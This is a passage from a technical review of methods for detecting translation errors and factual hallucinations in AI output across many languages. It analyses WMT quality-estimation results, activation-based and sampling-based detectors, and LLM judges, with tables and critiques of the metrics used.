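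Another remedy is to match sentences before scoring them. SEGALE-QE, a 2025 entry, splits the source and the translation into sentences, pairs them up, gives any sentence without a match an error score of 25, the worst possible, and averages the scores. If nine sentences in a text score 2 and the translation omits the tenth, the average is (9 × 2 + 25) / 10 = 4.3, which still looks good. A monitor should therefore report the unmatched sentence. The method depends on tools that can split and pair sentences in the language concerned.

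### The 2025 campaign by task and language

The 2025 campaign covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. The organisers chose difficult texts, many of them whole paragraphs. For 14 pairs, annotators marked errors and then scored each translation from 0 (broken) to 100 (perfect).

In the first task, QE systems predicted quality scores. The table shows how often they agreed with an annotator about which of two translations of the same text was better, or that the two were equally good. All five columns are for translation from English. Two rows are controls, in which one model scores only the translation and the other scores only the source.

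| | Icelandic | Estonian | Czech | Bhojpuri | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-25-QE | 67.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0% | 52.2% | 46.9% | 56.3% | 53.1% |
| CometKiwi | 65.1% | 54.2% | 49.7% | 46.8% | 36.9% |
| Control: translation only | 66.0% | 57.1% | 52.3% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Control: source only | 13.1% | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 37.0% |

The source-only control gives every translation of a text the same score, so when comparing two translations it is right only if the annotator scored them equally. In Egyptian Arabic, CometKiwi and MetricX-25-QE did no better than this control. Many translation systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect. CometKiwi also ranked the systems largely in reverse order, with an agreement of 0.14, compared with about 0.5 for a random ranking. This is probably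 because it gave high scores to good Modern Standard Arabic, which the annotators counted as a failure.

All the QE systems did better in Icelandic than in Czech, although Czech has far more data, so resource level does not explain the rest of the table. Translations into Icelandic probably differ more in quality, which makes the better one easier to pick.

The translation-only control beat CometKiwi in Icelandic, Estonian and Czech, and on average over the 14 pairs with reference translations (49.4% against 48.4%). The control never receives the source, so it cannot recognise a fluent hallucination. Because bad translations often read badly, a model can agree with human scores without comparing the translation to the source. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence that a QE model catches hallucinations, although this result does not show that CometKiwi ignores the source.

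GEMBA-v2, the best entry that works without a reference translation, scored 53.3% on the same average. This was below the 55.4% scored by chrF, a simple program that counts the letter sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and could not fully explain it. However, a monitor can't use chrF on new text, because new text has no reference translation.

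They also warn against judging a translation system by a score its developers used to train it. When they removed systems likely to have been tuned this way, the ranking agreement of COMET-22, a relative of CometKiwi that uses references, rose from 0.71 to 0.77. A team should therefore ask how its translation model was tuned before choosing a QE model to monitor it.

#### Catastrophic translations

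The most useful result for monitoring is the QE systems' F1 at finding *catastrophic* translations, those that an annotator scored below 10 out of 100. The table gives it for six target languages. The organisers used the human scores to pick the best threshold for each system and language, so a monitor without those scores would probably do worse.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Serbian | Bhojpuri | Icelandic | Estonian | Russian |
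|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98% | 86% | 78% | 46% | 24% | 13% |
| Claude 4 | 77% | 73% | 61% | 49% | 19% | 16% |
| CometKiwi | 84% | 55% | 58% | 41% | 14% | 13% |
| MetricX-25-QE | 77% | 51% | 45% | 45% | 17% | 13% |
| Control: source only | 76% | 8% | 18% | 26% | 14% | 13% |

The Arabic scores look high only because catastrophic translations were so common. If a share *p* of the translations is catastrophic, flagging all of them gives a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so

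F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

This equals 76% when *p* is about 61%. The source-only control and several other systems scored exactly 76%, which suggests that they did little more than flag everything. Claude 4 and MetricX-25-QE scored only slightly higher.

Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. A few lines of code can detect this without a QE model, and the same check works wherever the required script differs from the likely wrong one. Egyptian Arabic needs a dialect identifier instead. In Estonian and Russian, the two annotators seldom agreed about which translations were catastrophic, so the low scores in those languages may be due to unreliable labels as much as to weak detectors.

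#### Marking and correcting errors

The second task was to mark the wrong words, and it was scored by character-level F1, which is a harsh measure. If an annotator marks all 22 characters of "I don't speak Spanish!" and a detector marks only the seven in "Spanish", the detector has found the main mistake, but its recall is 32% and its F1 is 48%.

Even so, the best entry, a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model called GemSpanEval, averaged an F1 of only 13%, compared with 47% for a second annotator. From English into Ukrainian, the first annotator had also marked 37% of the text that GemSpanEval marked as wrong, but GemSpanEval found only 2% of the text that the annotator had marked, so a reviewer who read only the words it marked would miss nearly all the errors.

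GemSpanEval's highest F1, 35%, was in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with very little data. Annotators often marked whole Maasai passages as wrong, frequently because they were hallucinated, so almost anything GemSpanEval marked was part of an error. The score therefore doesn't show that Maasai errors are easy to locate. In Japanese, the second annotator reached only 12%, so even a good detector could hardly score well.

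In the third task, systems had to correct translations in six languages. Only one entry improved the average score in all six, by retranslating the text with another model. The score came from CometKiwi, which can miss partial errors, so a team should check such corrections before sending them out automatically.

Lavie and colleagues conclude that robustness across diverse languages remains a major challenge in all three tasks. Their results support this, although the challenge includes several separate problems: the wrong dialect, too little data, and disagreement among annotators.

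### What changed in 2026

The successor campaign, presented in October 2026, expanded to 21 language pairs. According to WMT (2026), the new target languages included Armenian, Kazakh and Thai, as well as three very small languages, Ladin and Ligurian (both spoken in Italy) and Northern Sámi (spoken in northern Scandinavia). The organisers replaced the correction task with deciding whether a passage is free of errors and can be released without human review, which is much closer to monitoring. They dropped English–Korean because they could not obtain human evaluations, so even a language with plenty of text, as Korean has, can lack in-language labels.

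*Hy-MT3* reproduces some of the organisers' score-prediction results, averaged over eight priority directions. The table's middle column shows how closely differences between a system's scores followed differences between human scores. The last column shows agreement on the ranking of translation systems.

| | Needs a reference | Individual passages | Ranking of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
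| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The strongest language models now beat chrF on individual passages without using a reference. How much of this is progress is unclear, because the organisers also changed the measure, the annotation method and the references. In 2025, professional translators wrote the references from scratch. In 2026, the references came from edited machine translations or synthetic ones, which may have disadvantaged methods that rely on them. CometKiwi's low position is easier to interpret because it uses no reference.

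The choice of language model seems to matter more than the details of the prompt. Tencent's own evaluator, TransRubric, also runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash but with more elaborate instructions, and it scored 0.744 on individual passages, compared with 0.736 for the simpler instructions. The entry based on Llama 3.3 70B scored far below both. All these figures are averages, which could hide a failure like the one in Egyptian Arabic in 2025, so a team should check the result for its own language before relying on any of them.

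The new human labels also don't separate hallucinations from other errors. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the human evaluation behind the campaign, none labeled by type, so an invented sentence and a wrong case ending may both appear as "major". A detector trained on these labels would learn to find translation errors in general. A team would need to label a sample by type to learn what share of the hallucinations it catches.

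### Languages with few or no human scores

Omnilingual MT is a translation system for 1,600 languages, and the human scores used to train a QE model will cover only a small fraction of them. The model can still score translations in the other languages, but those scores may not reflect translation quality.

Quality estimation scores seem to be rather unreliable for many African languages. One test set from the 2025 campaign has almost 12,800 human scores for 11 language pairs that combine African languages with English, French or Portuguese. Lavie and colleagues report that most systems had a rank correlation with the human scores below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For Portuguese and Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the correlations were around 0.1. MetricX-25, the strongest of the trained entries, did about as well as chrF.

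Teams without human quality scores often test QE systems on artificial errors. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe preparing a QE system for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages and damaged half of them by changing punctuation, deleting words, and inserting random Sámi words or pieces of the source. They call the result somewhat artificial and nowhere near equivalent to real test data. A detector could pass this test by flagging broken sentences and still miss fluent hallucinations.

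Obeysekara and Jayatilleke went further with Sinhala, the main language of Sri Lanka. They altered correct English translations by swapping names, changing numbers, replacing words with their opposites, or exchanging subject and object. They also had a translation model rewrite some sentences with high randomness. Then they trained mDeBERTa-v3, a small multilingual model, to flag the altered words.

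On test sentences with the same kinds of errors it was trained on, the detector had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for both LaBSE and the translation model's confidence. The comparison favours the detector, because the other two had not been trained on these errors. Adding LaBSE to the detector improved the ranking slightly, but adding confidence did not help.

All the changes were made to the English text, so a detector might have learned to spot odd English without using the Sinhala. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke tested this by pairing correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences. The detector flagged all of them, compared with 4.5% when the sources were right, so it does use the source. But a version trained without any Sinhala still reached an AUROC of 0.85, so many of the artificial errors could be detected from the English alone.

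They then ran the detector on 1,485 translations from each of eight real translation systems. It flagged 51 from the smaller version of NLLB-200, an open model from Meta, and 433 from OPUS-MT, another open system. Nobody labelled these translations, so it is unclear how many of the flags were right. With a false alarm rate of 4.5%, the detector would flag about 67 of 1,485 correct translations, so all 51 NLLB-200 flags could be false alarms. That rate is much too low to explain the 433 OPUS-MT flags, though the rate may be higher on real output.

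There is some reason to expect this. The training data often labeled a synonym as an error, such as "stated" where the original translation had "said". Colloquial Sinhala also tends to leave out the subject of a sentence, which English needs, so the detector can flag a correct "he" as an addition. The detector also cannot learn to find omissions, because the training labels mark only words that are present.

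The test with mismatched sources is worth copying because it needs no labels and no speaker of the language. A team can shuffle the sources in each language and count how many mismatched pairs its QE model flags. It can also delete a sentence from each longer translation and check whether the score falls. If the model fails either test in Urdu, the team should not use it to monitor Urdu translations. Passing shows only that the model can catch gross errors, so the team still needs labels in that language.

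### What QE cannot check

Quality estimation (QE) needs a source text to compare the output with, so it can't check answers that a model gives from memory. Summaries have a source, but they leave things out on purpose, and a QE model built for translation may treat those omissions as errors.

QE also does not check whether the source text is true. If a service writes its answers in English and translates them into Bengali, a faithful translation of a false answer should get a high QE score. The service therefore has to check the facts separately, preferably in the English answer before translating it.

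A single wrong word can also be missed in a long text, since one wrong number in a 30-word sentence is only about 3% of the words. In the Sinhala study, the detector worked best when it flagged a sentence for even one suspicious word, with an F1 of about 0.96 on artificial errors. When it required more than 20% of the sentence to be suspicious, F1 fell to 0.57. A simple program that compares the numbers in the source and the translation is a useful addition for doses, dates and amounts of money, if it recognises how each language writes them.

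Wrong terms are even harder to catch. A QE model can't be expected to give a good translation such as *Verzeichnis* a lower score just because the client prefers *Ordner*, so the term check has to run alongside it.

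## Training one detector for all languages or one for each

Answers that a model gives from memory need a different detector from quality estimation, often a classifier trained on answers marked as correct or hallucinated. A team with users in many languages can train on English labels alone and rely on cross-lingual transfer, train a separate detector for each language, or train one shared detector on labels from all of them. English-only training needs the least labeling but often fails badly. A shared detector usually does about as well as separate ones, or better, but in the main comparisons it was trained on labels in every language it was tested on.

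### Detectors that use activations or repeated answers

Datta and colleagues compared three kinds of detector. The first is a small neural network trained to predict whether an answer is correct from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. They recorded the activations in the model's last layer as it produced the first token of the answer. One version of the detector uses the output of the layer's attention module, which gathers information from earlier words. The other uses the output of the layer's fully connected part, which then processes that information.

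*SelfCheckGPT* checks whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly. The model answers once with its most likely words and 20 more times with some randomness, and the detector measures how unusual the words of the first answer are among the other 20. For a one-word answer, the score is roughly the share of the 20 that use a different word. If the model first answers "Albemarle", the score is about 0.9 when only two of the 20 agree and about 0.1 when 18 do.

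*Semantic entropy* uses the same 20 answers but groups them by meaning, so "Mertzon" and "The capital is Mertzon" should count as agreeing. Datta and colleagues put answers in the same group when their LaBSE embeddings had a cosine above 0.75. If *p* is the total probability of the answers in a group, the detector's score is

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If 20 answers are equally likely, four groups of five give an entropy of 1.39, while a group of 19 and a single outlier give 0.20. High entropy indicates high uncertainty in the model's answers.

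The two methods based on repeated answers need no labels and no access to the model's internals, so they also work on commercial models that return only text. But they require 20 extra answers for every question, and they miss errors that the model makes every time. The classifier takes very little compute to run, but a team has to train a new one whenever it changes models.

### Results in five languages

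To test the detectors, Datta and colleagues built *mTREx*, which has about 2,500 questions each on capitals, the countries that places are in, and official languages. GPT-4o-mini translated the questions from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and the researchers judged about 90% of a sample of 600 translations correct. Most mistakes were in how names were written. The researchers also used about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, an academic test that does not cover Urdu.

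Four open models answered the questions: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows their average results on capitals, with AUROC multiplied by 100.

| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| Fully connected classifier, one per language | 79 | 75 | 71 | 74 | 70 |
| Attention classifier, one per language | 80 | 74 | 70 | 71 | 70 |
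| Attention classifier, English labels only | 80 | 62 | 54 | 56 | 52 |
| Attention classifier, labels in all five | 78 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 74 | 70 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| Semantic entropy | 71 | 64 | 59 | 61 | 59 |

In Bengali, accuracy was 64% lower than in English, but the AUROC of the fully connected classifier was only 6% lower. Both classifiers beat the two methods based on repeated answers in every language. The comparison favours the classifiers, though, because they were trained on about 2,000 labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the other methods used none.

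The attention classifier trained only on English had an AUROC 22% to 35% lower in the other languages than in English. In Urdu it scored 52, barely above chance, and for Mistral-7B alone it scored 41, worse than chance. It also did badly in German, although German has plenty of data and shares an alphabet with English. On the country questions, the fully connected classifier averaged 90 in German with German labels but only 57 with English ones. A team therefore can't assume that an English detector will work even in a closely related, high-resource language.

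Training the attention classifier on all five languages together brought its scores back to within three points of those from classifiers trained separately for each language. In Bengali, both approaches scored 71. This is good evidence that one classifier can serve several languages, but not that sharing one reduces the number of labels needed, because the shared classifier had as many Bengali labels as the separate Bengali one. The main saving for a team is having only one classifier to maintain.

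### Why English-only training can fail

Datta and colleagues explain the failure with a simplified example in which each answer's activations are reduced to a single number. In English, hallucinated answers cluster around −5 and correct ones around 5, while in Urdu hallucinated answers cluster around 10 and correct ones around −10. The two groups are easy to separate within either language, but the English rule, "above 0 is correct", misclassifies almost every Urdu answer.

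They conclude that such languages need separate classifiers. But in the example, a single classifier could learn that answers are correct below −7.5, hallucinated from −7.5 to 0, correct from 0 to 7.5, and hallucinated above 7.5. A network with a hidden layer can learn such a rule if it has labels from both languages, which may be why the shared classifier works. A complete reversal like the one in the example would give an AUROC near 0, but the average in Urdu is 52, which suggests that the pattern the classifier learned from English is mostly unrelated to the Urdu one.

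English labels transferred much better on the multiple-choice questions. On science and technology questions in Bengali, the attention classifier scored 62 when trained on English labels and 64 when trained on Bengali ones. The answer format could explain this, because the prompt told the model to begin its answer with A, B, C or D in every language. The activations for that first token may therefore be more alike across languages than when the answer begins with part of a name in Bengali script.

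### Whether detectors escape the low-resource effect

Datta and colleagues conclude that detectors' performance drops much less than that of the models themselves in low-resource languages. Their percentages exaggerate the difference, because a model's accuracy on capitals can fall almost to 0, while a detector that guesses at random still has an AUROC of about 50. Guessing also gives an accuracy of 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. The table below subtracts these chance levels from the averages for the fully connected classifier.

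| Questions | Accuracy above chance, English to Bengali | Loss | AUROC above chance, English to Bengali | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77 to 28 | 64% | 29 to 24 | 17% |
| Science and technology | 36 to 17 | 53% | 30 to 16 | 47% |
| Humanities | 41 to 17 | 59% | 29 to 12 | 59% |

The detector's performance still drops much less than the model's on capitals, but just as much on the humanities questions. Lucky guesses are a likely reason, since random guessing picks the right letter a quarter of the time, and the model's activations may not distinguish those answers from wrong guesses. Mistral-7B got 26% of the Bengali humanities questions right, about chance, and its detector's AUROC was 51. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open questions, so the results on capitals may be a better guide to how a detector would perform in a service that gives short factual answers.

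The labels also make the model's decline look steeper than it is. Datta and colleagues counted an answer on mTREx as correct if it contained the reference answer. This rule labeled a correct answer as a hallucination if it spelled the name differently, as happened with two Bengali spellings of Kingstown, the capital of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In English, the rule's errors were typically wrong answers counted as correct. For example, an answer that wrongly gave Hancock as the seat of Houghton County counted as correct because it contained "Houghton".

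When the researchers checked 50 of Llama-3.3-70B's answers about capitals in each language, 90% of the labels were right in English and 82% in Bengali. Suppose all the English errors were hallucinations marked as correct, and all the Bengali errors were correct answers marked as hallucinations. The model's real accuracy would then be 76% in English and 55% in Bengali, a relative drop of 28%, instead of 86% and 37%, a relative drop of 57%. Its detector's AUROC would drop by about 9% instead of 14%, if the detector scored the mislabelled answers like other answers of their true class. The detector would still decline less than the model, but the difference would be smaller.

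Even in English, its best language, the detector has an AUROC of about 80, which means it ranks a correct and an incorrect output the wrong way round about one time in five. Staying near that level in Bengali is therefore only a modest success. A similar AUROC across languages also doesn't guarantee that a shared threshold will catch the same share of errors in each.

*TPHR*, the ratio that Datta and colleagues use to summarise their results, has problems of its own:

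TPHR = log₁₀ (|change in accuracy| / |change in AUROC|)

TPHR compares the change in a model's accuracy with the change in its detector's AUROC, both relative to English. A TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. The paper treats high values as a sign of a robust detector. For Mistral-Small-24B on Bengali capitals, accuracy fell by 51 points and the fully connected classifier's AUROC rose by 1, giving a TPHR of 1.71. A 1-point fall in AUROC would have given the same result. If AUROC had risen by 10 points, TPHR would have dropped to 0.71, making a much better detector look less robust. TPHR also rises when the model's accuracy gets worse and the detector stays the same. A table of the accuracies and AUROCs is longer but much safer to use.

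Datta and colleagues suggest that detection still works in low-resource languages because the detector chooses between two labels, while the model has to choose among many thousands of tokens. They show that a model's probabilities are more spread out in these languages, while the detector's are not. This is weak evidence because it measures the detector's confidence rather than its accuracy. Mistral-7B answered only 7% of the country questions in Hindi correctly, so a detector could be very confident just by predicting a hallucination almost every time.

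Short factual questions may also be unusually easy to monitor. A detector could do fairly well by recognising that a question is about an obscure county, since models often get such questions wrong. That would help with similar questions but not with finding one wrong date in a five-sentence answer.

### Transfer in other models and languages

Detectors trained only on English work better for some models than for others. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested how well detectors transfer between English and Arabic, using a translated version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o labelled the answers of six open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC on the Arabic answers.

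| Model | Detector trained on Arabic | Detector trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Aya-23-8B | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| ALLaM-7B | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| SILMA-9B | 78.9 | 43.3 |

For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained on English labels worked as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic labels, but for SILMA-9B it did worse than chance. Transfer was worst for ALLaM and SILMA, the two models developed mainly for Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a more balanced mix of languages represent those languages more similarly. Two models are not enough to establish this, and with only 193 test questions, differences of a few points mean little. Transfer can also depend on direction. With Aya-23-8B, a detector trained on Arabic scored 57.3 on English, compared with 82.9 for one trained on English.

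Their detector differs from the one in the mTREx study in two ways that may help it transfer. It mostly measures how much the activations change between layers, instead of using the activations themselves. The researchers also rescaled each measurement separately in each language, because the models gave Arabic tokens systematically lower probabilities. This rescaling requires a batch of Arabic answers, but no Arabic labels.

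Detectors may do worse in languages with far fewer resources than Hindi and Bengali. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) translated two English question sets into French, Bengali and Amharic and trained a more elaborate detector on the activations of two 7-billion-parameter models. On one of the sets, with Mistral-7B, the detector's AUROC was 98 in English, 96 in French, 89 in Bengali and 78 in Amharic.

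The Bengali figures agree fairly well with those on mTREx, although the results as a whole seem to contradict the stability found there. In Bengali, the detector lost 19% of its above-chance English performance, close to the 17% loss on mTREx capitals. In Amharic, it lost 41%. However, the design differs from that of mTREx because the model read answers supplied with the questions instead of writing its own. In the other set, the correct answers were reference answers and the wrong ones came from a small language model, so the detector may have partly learned to distinguish their styles.

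People who speak two languages often mix them in one sentence, which makes it hard to choose a detector to check the answer. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) studied mixed Hindi and English with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers trained on Hindi had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on the mixed text, and those trained on English had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.94.

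These scores are probably too high. Singh made the mixed questions by replacing words in the same Hindi questions used to train the Hindi classifiers, so most of each question was already in their training data. The labels are also doubtful, because they mark only 3.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's Hindi answers as correct, although the model was given a passage containing the answer. String matching may have rejected many correct answers, perhaps because they were in English. If so, the classifiers may have learned to recognise the language of an answer.

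### One detector for 30 languages

The detectors above use a model's activations. The Llama-3-8B detector that ul Islam and colleagues used to estimate hallucination rates instead marks the words that a reference text does not support. They trained this shared detector on about 30,000 English examples translated into all 30 languages, and for comparison they trained a separate detector on each language's translations. The table gives F1 scores for both approaches at finding hallucinated tokens in MFAVA, measured against human labels.

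| | German | Chinese | Arabic | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detector | 58.0 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Shared detector | 65.0 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 65.5 | 72.5 |

In all five languages, the shared detector scored higher than the single-language detectors, by 3.6 to 7.2 points against human labels and 7.2 to 11.5 points against GPT-4's labels. The larger gains on GPT-4's labels are a reason to trust the human labels more, because GPT-4 also inserted the errors in the training data. The shared detector may have become better at recognising the kind of error GPT-4 inserts, which would be less useful on other models' answers.

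Pooling translations can help even though the German and Turkish examples contain the same facts and the same mistakes, because machine translation damages some examples, for instance by dropping an inserted error while its label stays. If this happened to one example in ten in each language, independently, the shared detector would still train on about 26 good versions of any damaged German example from the other 29 languages, while a German detector would train only on the bad one. The variety of languages may also lead the detector to compare the answer with the reference text instead of memorising German phrases.

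The experiment did not test these explanations. The shared detector also had 30 times as much training text, even if much of it was repetitive. A useful control would be to train a German detector on 30 different German translations of each example. If it did as well as the shared detector, the benefit would come from repetition rather than the mix of languages.

### Pooling answers that are not translations

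PsiloQA, a dataset with 14 languages, is a better test of whether pooling languages helps more generally. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o write questions from Wikipedia passages in each language and having 24 language models answer them without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and marked the wrong words. The models were therefore not told to make errors, and the examples are not simply repeated across languages.

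Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a multilingual model with 307 million parameters, separately on each language and then on all 14 together. They used *intersection over union* (IoU) to measure how well the detectors located error spans. IoU is the number of characters that both the detector and the label mark, divided by the number that either marks. If the label covers "Harbor Beach" and the detector marks only "Beach", IoU is 5/12, or 42%.

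The shared detector had a higher IoU than the separate detectors in 13 of the 14 languages. The exception was English, which had nearly 23,000 training examples. There, the shared detector scored 70.7% and the separate one 72.1%. The shared detector helped most in languages with little training data. The seven languages with fewer than 4,000 examples gained 9.8 points on average, and the six with roughly 5,000 to 7,000 gained 6.5. German gained the most, 15.3 points, because it had the fewest examples in this dataset, about 1,500. The number of labeled examples a team has in a language therefore matters more here than the language's general resource level.

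GPT-4o's labels could favour a detector trained on more of GPT-4o's output, so the results on human labels matter. On Mu-SHROOM, a test set that people labelled in the same 14 languages, the shared detector again had the higher IoU in 12. It was slightly worse in English and much worse in Finnish (51.7% against 61.7%). On a second measure, how well the detector ranks characters by their likelihood of being wrong, it was worse in Finnish and Chinese. Each language has only about 100 to 150 test answers, so it is hard to tell whether Finnish is a real exception. Still, a team should keep a separate detector for comparison in any language where it has enough labels to train one.

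LettuceDetect, a detector trained only on an English dataset called RAGTruth, also did poorly in Hindi, with an IoU of 17%. When Rykov and colleagues trained the same underlying model on all of PsiloQA, it reached 54%. But its English score also rose, from 43% to 68%, so some of the Hindi gain came from training data that resembled the test, not just from having Hindi labels.

### How many labels each language needs

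On this evidence, a shared detector trained on labels from every language is the best starting point. Thoresen and Smart trained 30 separate classifiers for their benchmark, but a shared one would have been worth trying, especially for Icelandic.

Using a language model to write the labels makes this affordable. GPT-4o's labels for PsiloQA cost about $535 in total. They agreed with human labels about as well as human annotators agreed with one another, but Rykov and colleagues checked this on only 100 English answers. A team could get thousands of Bengali labels the same way, but Bengali speakers would need to check a sample before the team relied on the labels.

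The comparisons do not show how few labels would be enough. Datta and colleagues used about 2,000 per language on mTREx, and the language with the fewest labels in PsiloQA had about 1,500. A team can find out by training the shared detector on all its other languages plus 0, 50, 200 or 500 Bengali labels, and testing each version on the same held-out Bengali answers. If the questions are translations of one another, all translations of a question should be in the same set, training or test, so that the detector can't score well by recognising a question it has already seen in English. The version trained without Bengali labels is the most useful for planning, because it shows what to expect in the next language the team adds.

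## Using language models as judges and checking claims against evidence

A team with no labels to train a detector can ask a language model to act as a *judge*. The judge reads instructions and an answer, usually with some evidence, and decides whether the answer is right. The same instructions work in any language the model can read, so extending a judge from two languages to thirty takes little effort. But judges tend to catch fewer errors in languages with little data. In a test on four South African languages, supplying relevant facts closed about half the gap with English.

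### How a claim check works

A long answer may contain ten correct statements and one wrong one, so a single verdict on the whole answer isn't very useful. The usual procedure splits the answer into short claims and searches for evidence on each one. The judge then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. At each step, a team can work in the language of the answer or translate into English first.

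| Step | In the answer's language | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Split into claims | The model may split badly in a language it knows poorly | The translation may remove an error or add one |
| Search for evidence | There may be few sources | A garbled name can lead to the wrong page |
| Judge each claim | The judge may read the language poorly | The judge sees only the translation |
| Mark the wrong words | The words are already in the answer | Someone has to trace them back to the original |

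Suppose a model correctly answers in Hindi that the seat of Irion County is Mertzon. A translation program might turn the Hindi spelling into "Iron County", the name of counties in Utah and three other states. A search could then find that the seat of Iron County, Utah, is Parowan, and the judge would mark the correct answer as false. Searching in Hindi avoids this mistake but may find no page about the county.

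Splitting an answer into claims can remove context needed to check them. Japanese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so a claim such as "moved to Paris in 1920" may no longer show who moved. The number of claims can also differ between languages. If the splitter finds five claims in the English version of an answer and three in the Hindi version, the same error makes up 20% of the claims in English and 33% in Hindi.

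*UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of marking unsupported text in English. The marked words had an IoU (overlap with human labels) of 22% when the model checked individual claims and 56% when it was asked to copy out the unsupported text directly. The claim-based check identified false facts reasonably well, but the model could not reliably trace them back to the exact words. A monitor that only has to flag the whole answer would not need to locate those words.

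Mistakes also accumulate. If splitting, searching and judging each work for 90% of claims, independently of one another, the whole check works for 73%. If each step works for only 80%, the whole check works for 51%.

### Parallel statements in English and four South African languages

*Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested judges on statements from the South African government's services website in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked out facts that appeared in both the English text and its counterpart, then changed one detail in the same way in both. In one pair, it changed the issuer of identity documents from the Department of Home Affairs to the Department of Social Development. Each language has 1,750 true statements and 1,750 altered ones.

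Four open models judged each statement, first from memory and then with related facts in the prompt. The table gives their F1 scores in percent, without and with those facts.

| | English | isiXhosa | isiZulu | Sesotho | Sepedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 86.4 / 91.4 | 78.1 / 89.1 | 75.1 / 87.3 | 73.2 / 86.4 | 71.3 / 85.5 |
| Aya-101 (11B) | 78.2 / 83.7 | 73.2 / 81.4 | 70.3 / 79.5 | 69.1 / 78.7 | 67.2 / 77.9 |
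| T0++ (11B) | 76.2 / 82.2 | 68.2 / 80.2 | 64.4 / 77.9 | 62.3 / 76.4 | 59.1 / 74.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 72.3 / 76.8 | 59.2 / 68.4 | 55.4 / 64.8 | 53.4 / 63.3 | 51.2 / 62.1 |

All four models did best in English and worst in Sepedi. Half of the statements are false, so a judge that flagged every statement as false would have an F1 of 67%. Without supplied facts, Llama 3.1 scored below that in all four South African languages, and T0++ did in three of them.

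The judges mostly failed by missing errors. In other languages, they missed on average 21.7% of the errors they had caught in English but wrongly flagged only 4.7% of true statements. Ralethe and Buys present this as a ratio of 4.6 to 1, but the two percentages probably have different denominators. In an appendix that gives both kinds of change as shares of all statements, the verdict changed from "hallucination" in English to "factual" in the other language for 14.6% of statements and in the opposite direction for 4.7%, a ratio of about 3 to 1.

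On either count, this bias is the more dangerous one for a monitor, because it makes Sepedi output look safer than it is. Ralethe and Buys suggest that models accept statements less readily in English because English training text gets more fact-checking. A simpler explanation is that a judge accepts a statement when it has no information that contradicts it.

The gap between languages also varied by type of error. Gemma 3's F1 was 15.9 points lower in the South African languages than in English for wrong organisations and people, 12.9 points lower for times, 12.1 for places and only 6.1 for numbers. The gap may be smaller for numbers because they are often written the same way across languages. For example, a false contribution rate of "3.5%" is still written "3.5%" in isiXhosa, whereas the Department of Home Affairs becomes *UMnyango Wezasekhaya* in isiZulu.

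The abstract wrongly states that the models detected "up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations" in the South African languages. That percentage is Llama 3.1's average drop in F1 relative to English, from about 72% to 55%, and F1 depends on false alarms as well as on how many hallucinations a model detects.

#### How much the supplied facts helped

The supplied facts came from a knowledge base built from two general collections, ConceptNet and DBpedia. The model received up to five facts per statement, such as which department handles identity documents. Ralethe and Buys report that this reduced the gap with English by 59.4% on average, but averaging their F1 scores over the four models and four languages gives a reduction of 49%, from 12.6 to 6.4 points. Excluding Llama 3.1, whose gap shrank least, would give 59%, but they do not mention excluding any model.

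For organisations and people, Gemma 3's gap fell from 15.9 to 6.2 points, and even halving it would be a large improvement. But Ralethe and Buys describe their retrieval as near-perfect and the gains as an upper bound, because a real search would sometimes return nothing or the wrong page. Each altered statement also had only one wrong detail, which a single fact can disprove, while real answers often contain several related errors.

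Some of the gain may come from English translations in the prompts rather than from the facts. The paper's example prompt includes an English translation of the isiZulu statement, although the general template does not. If the test prompts also included translations, they made the task easier in the South African languages.

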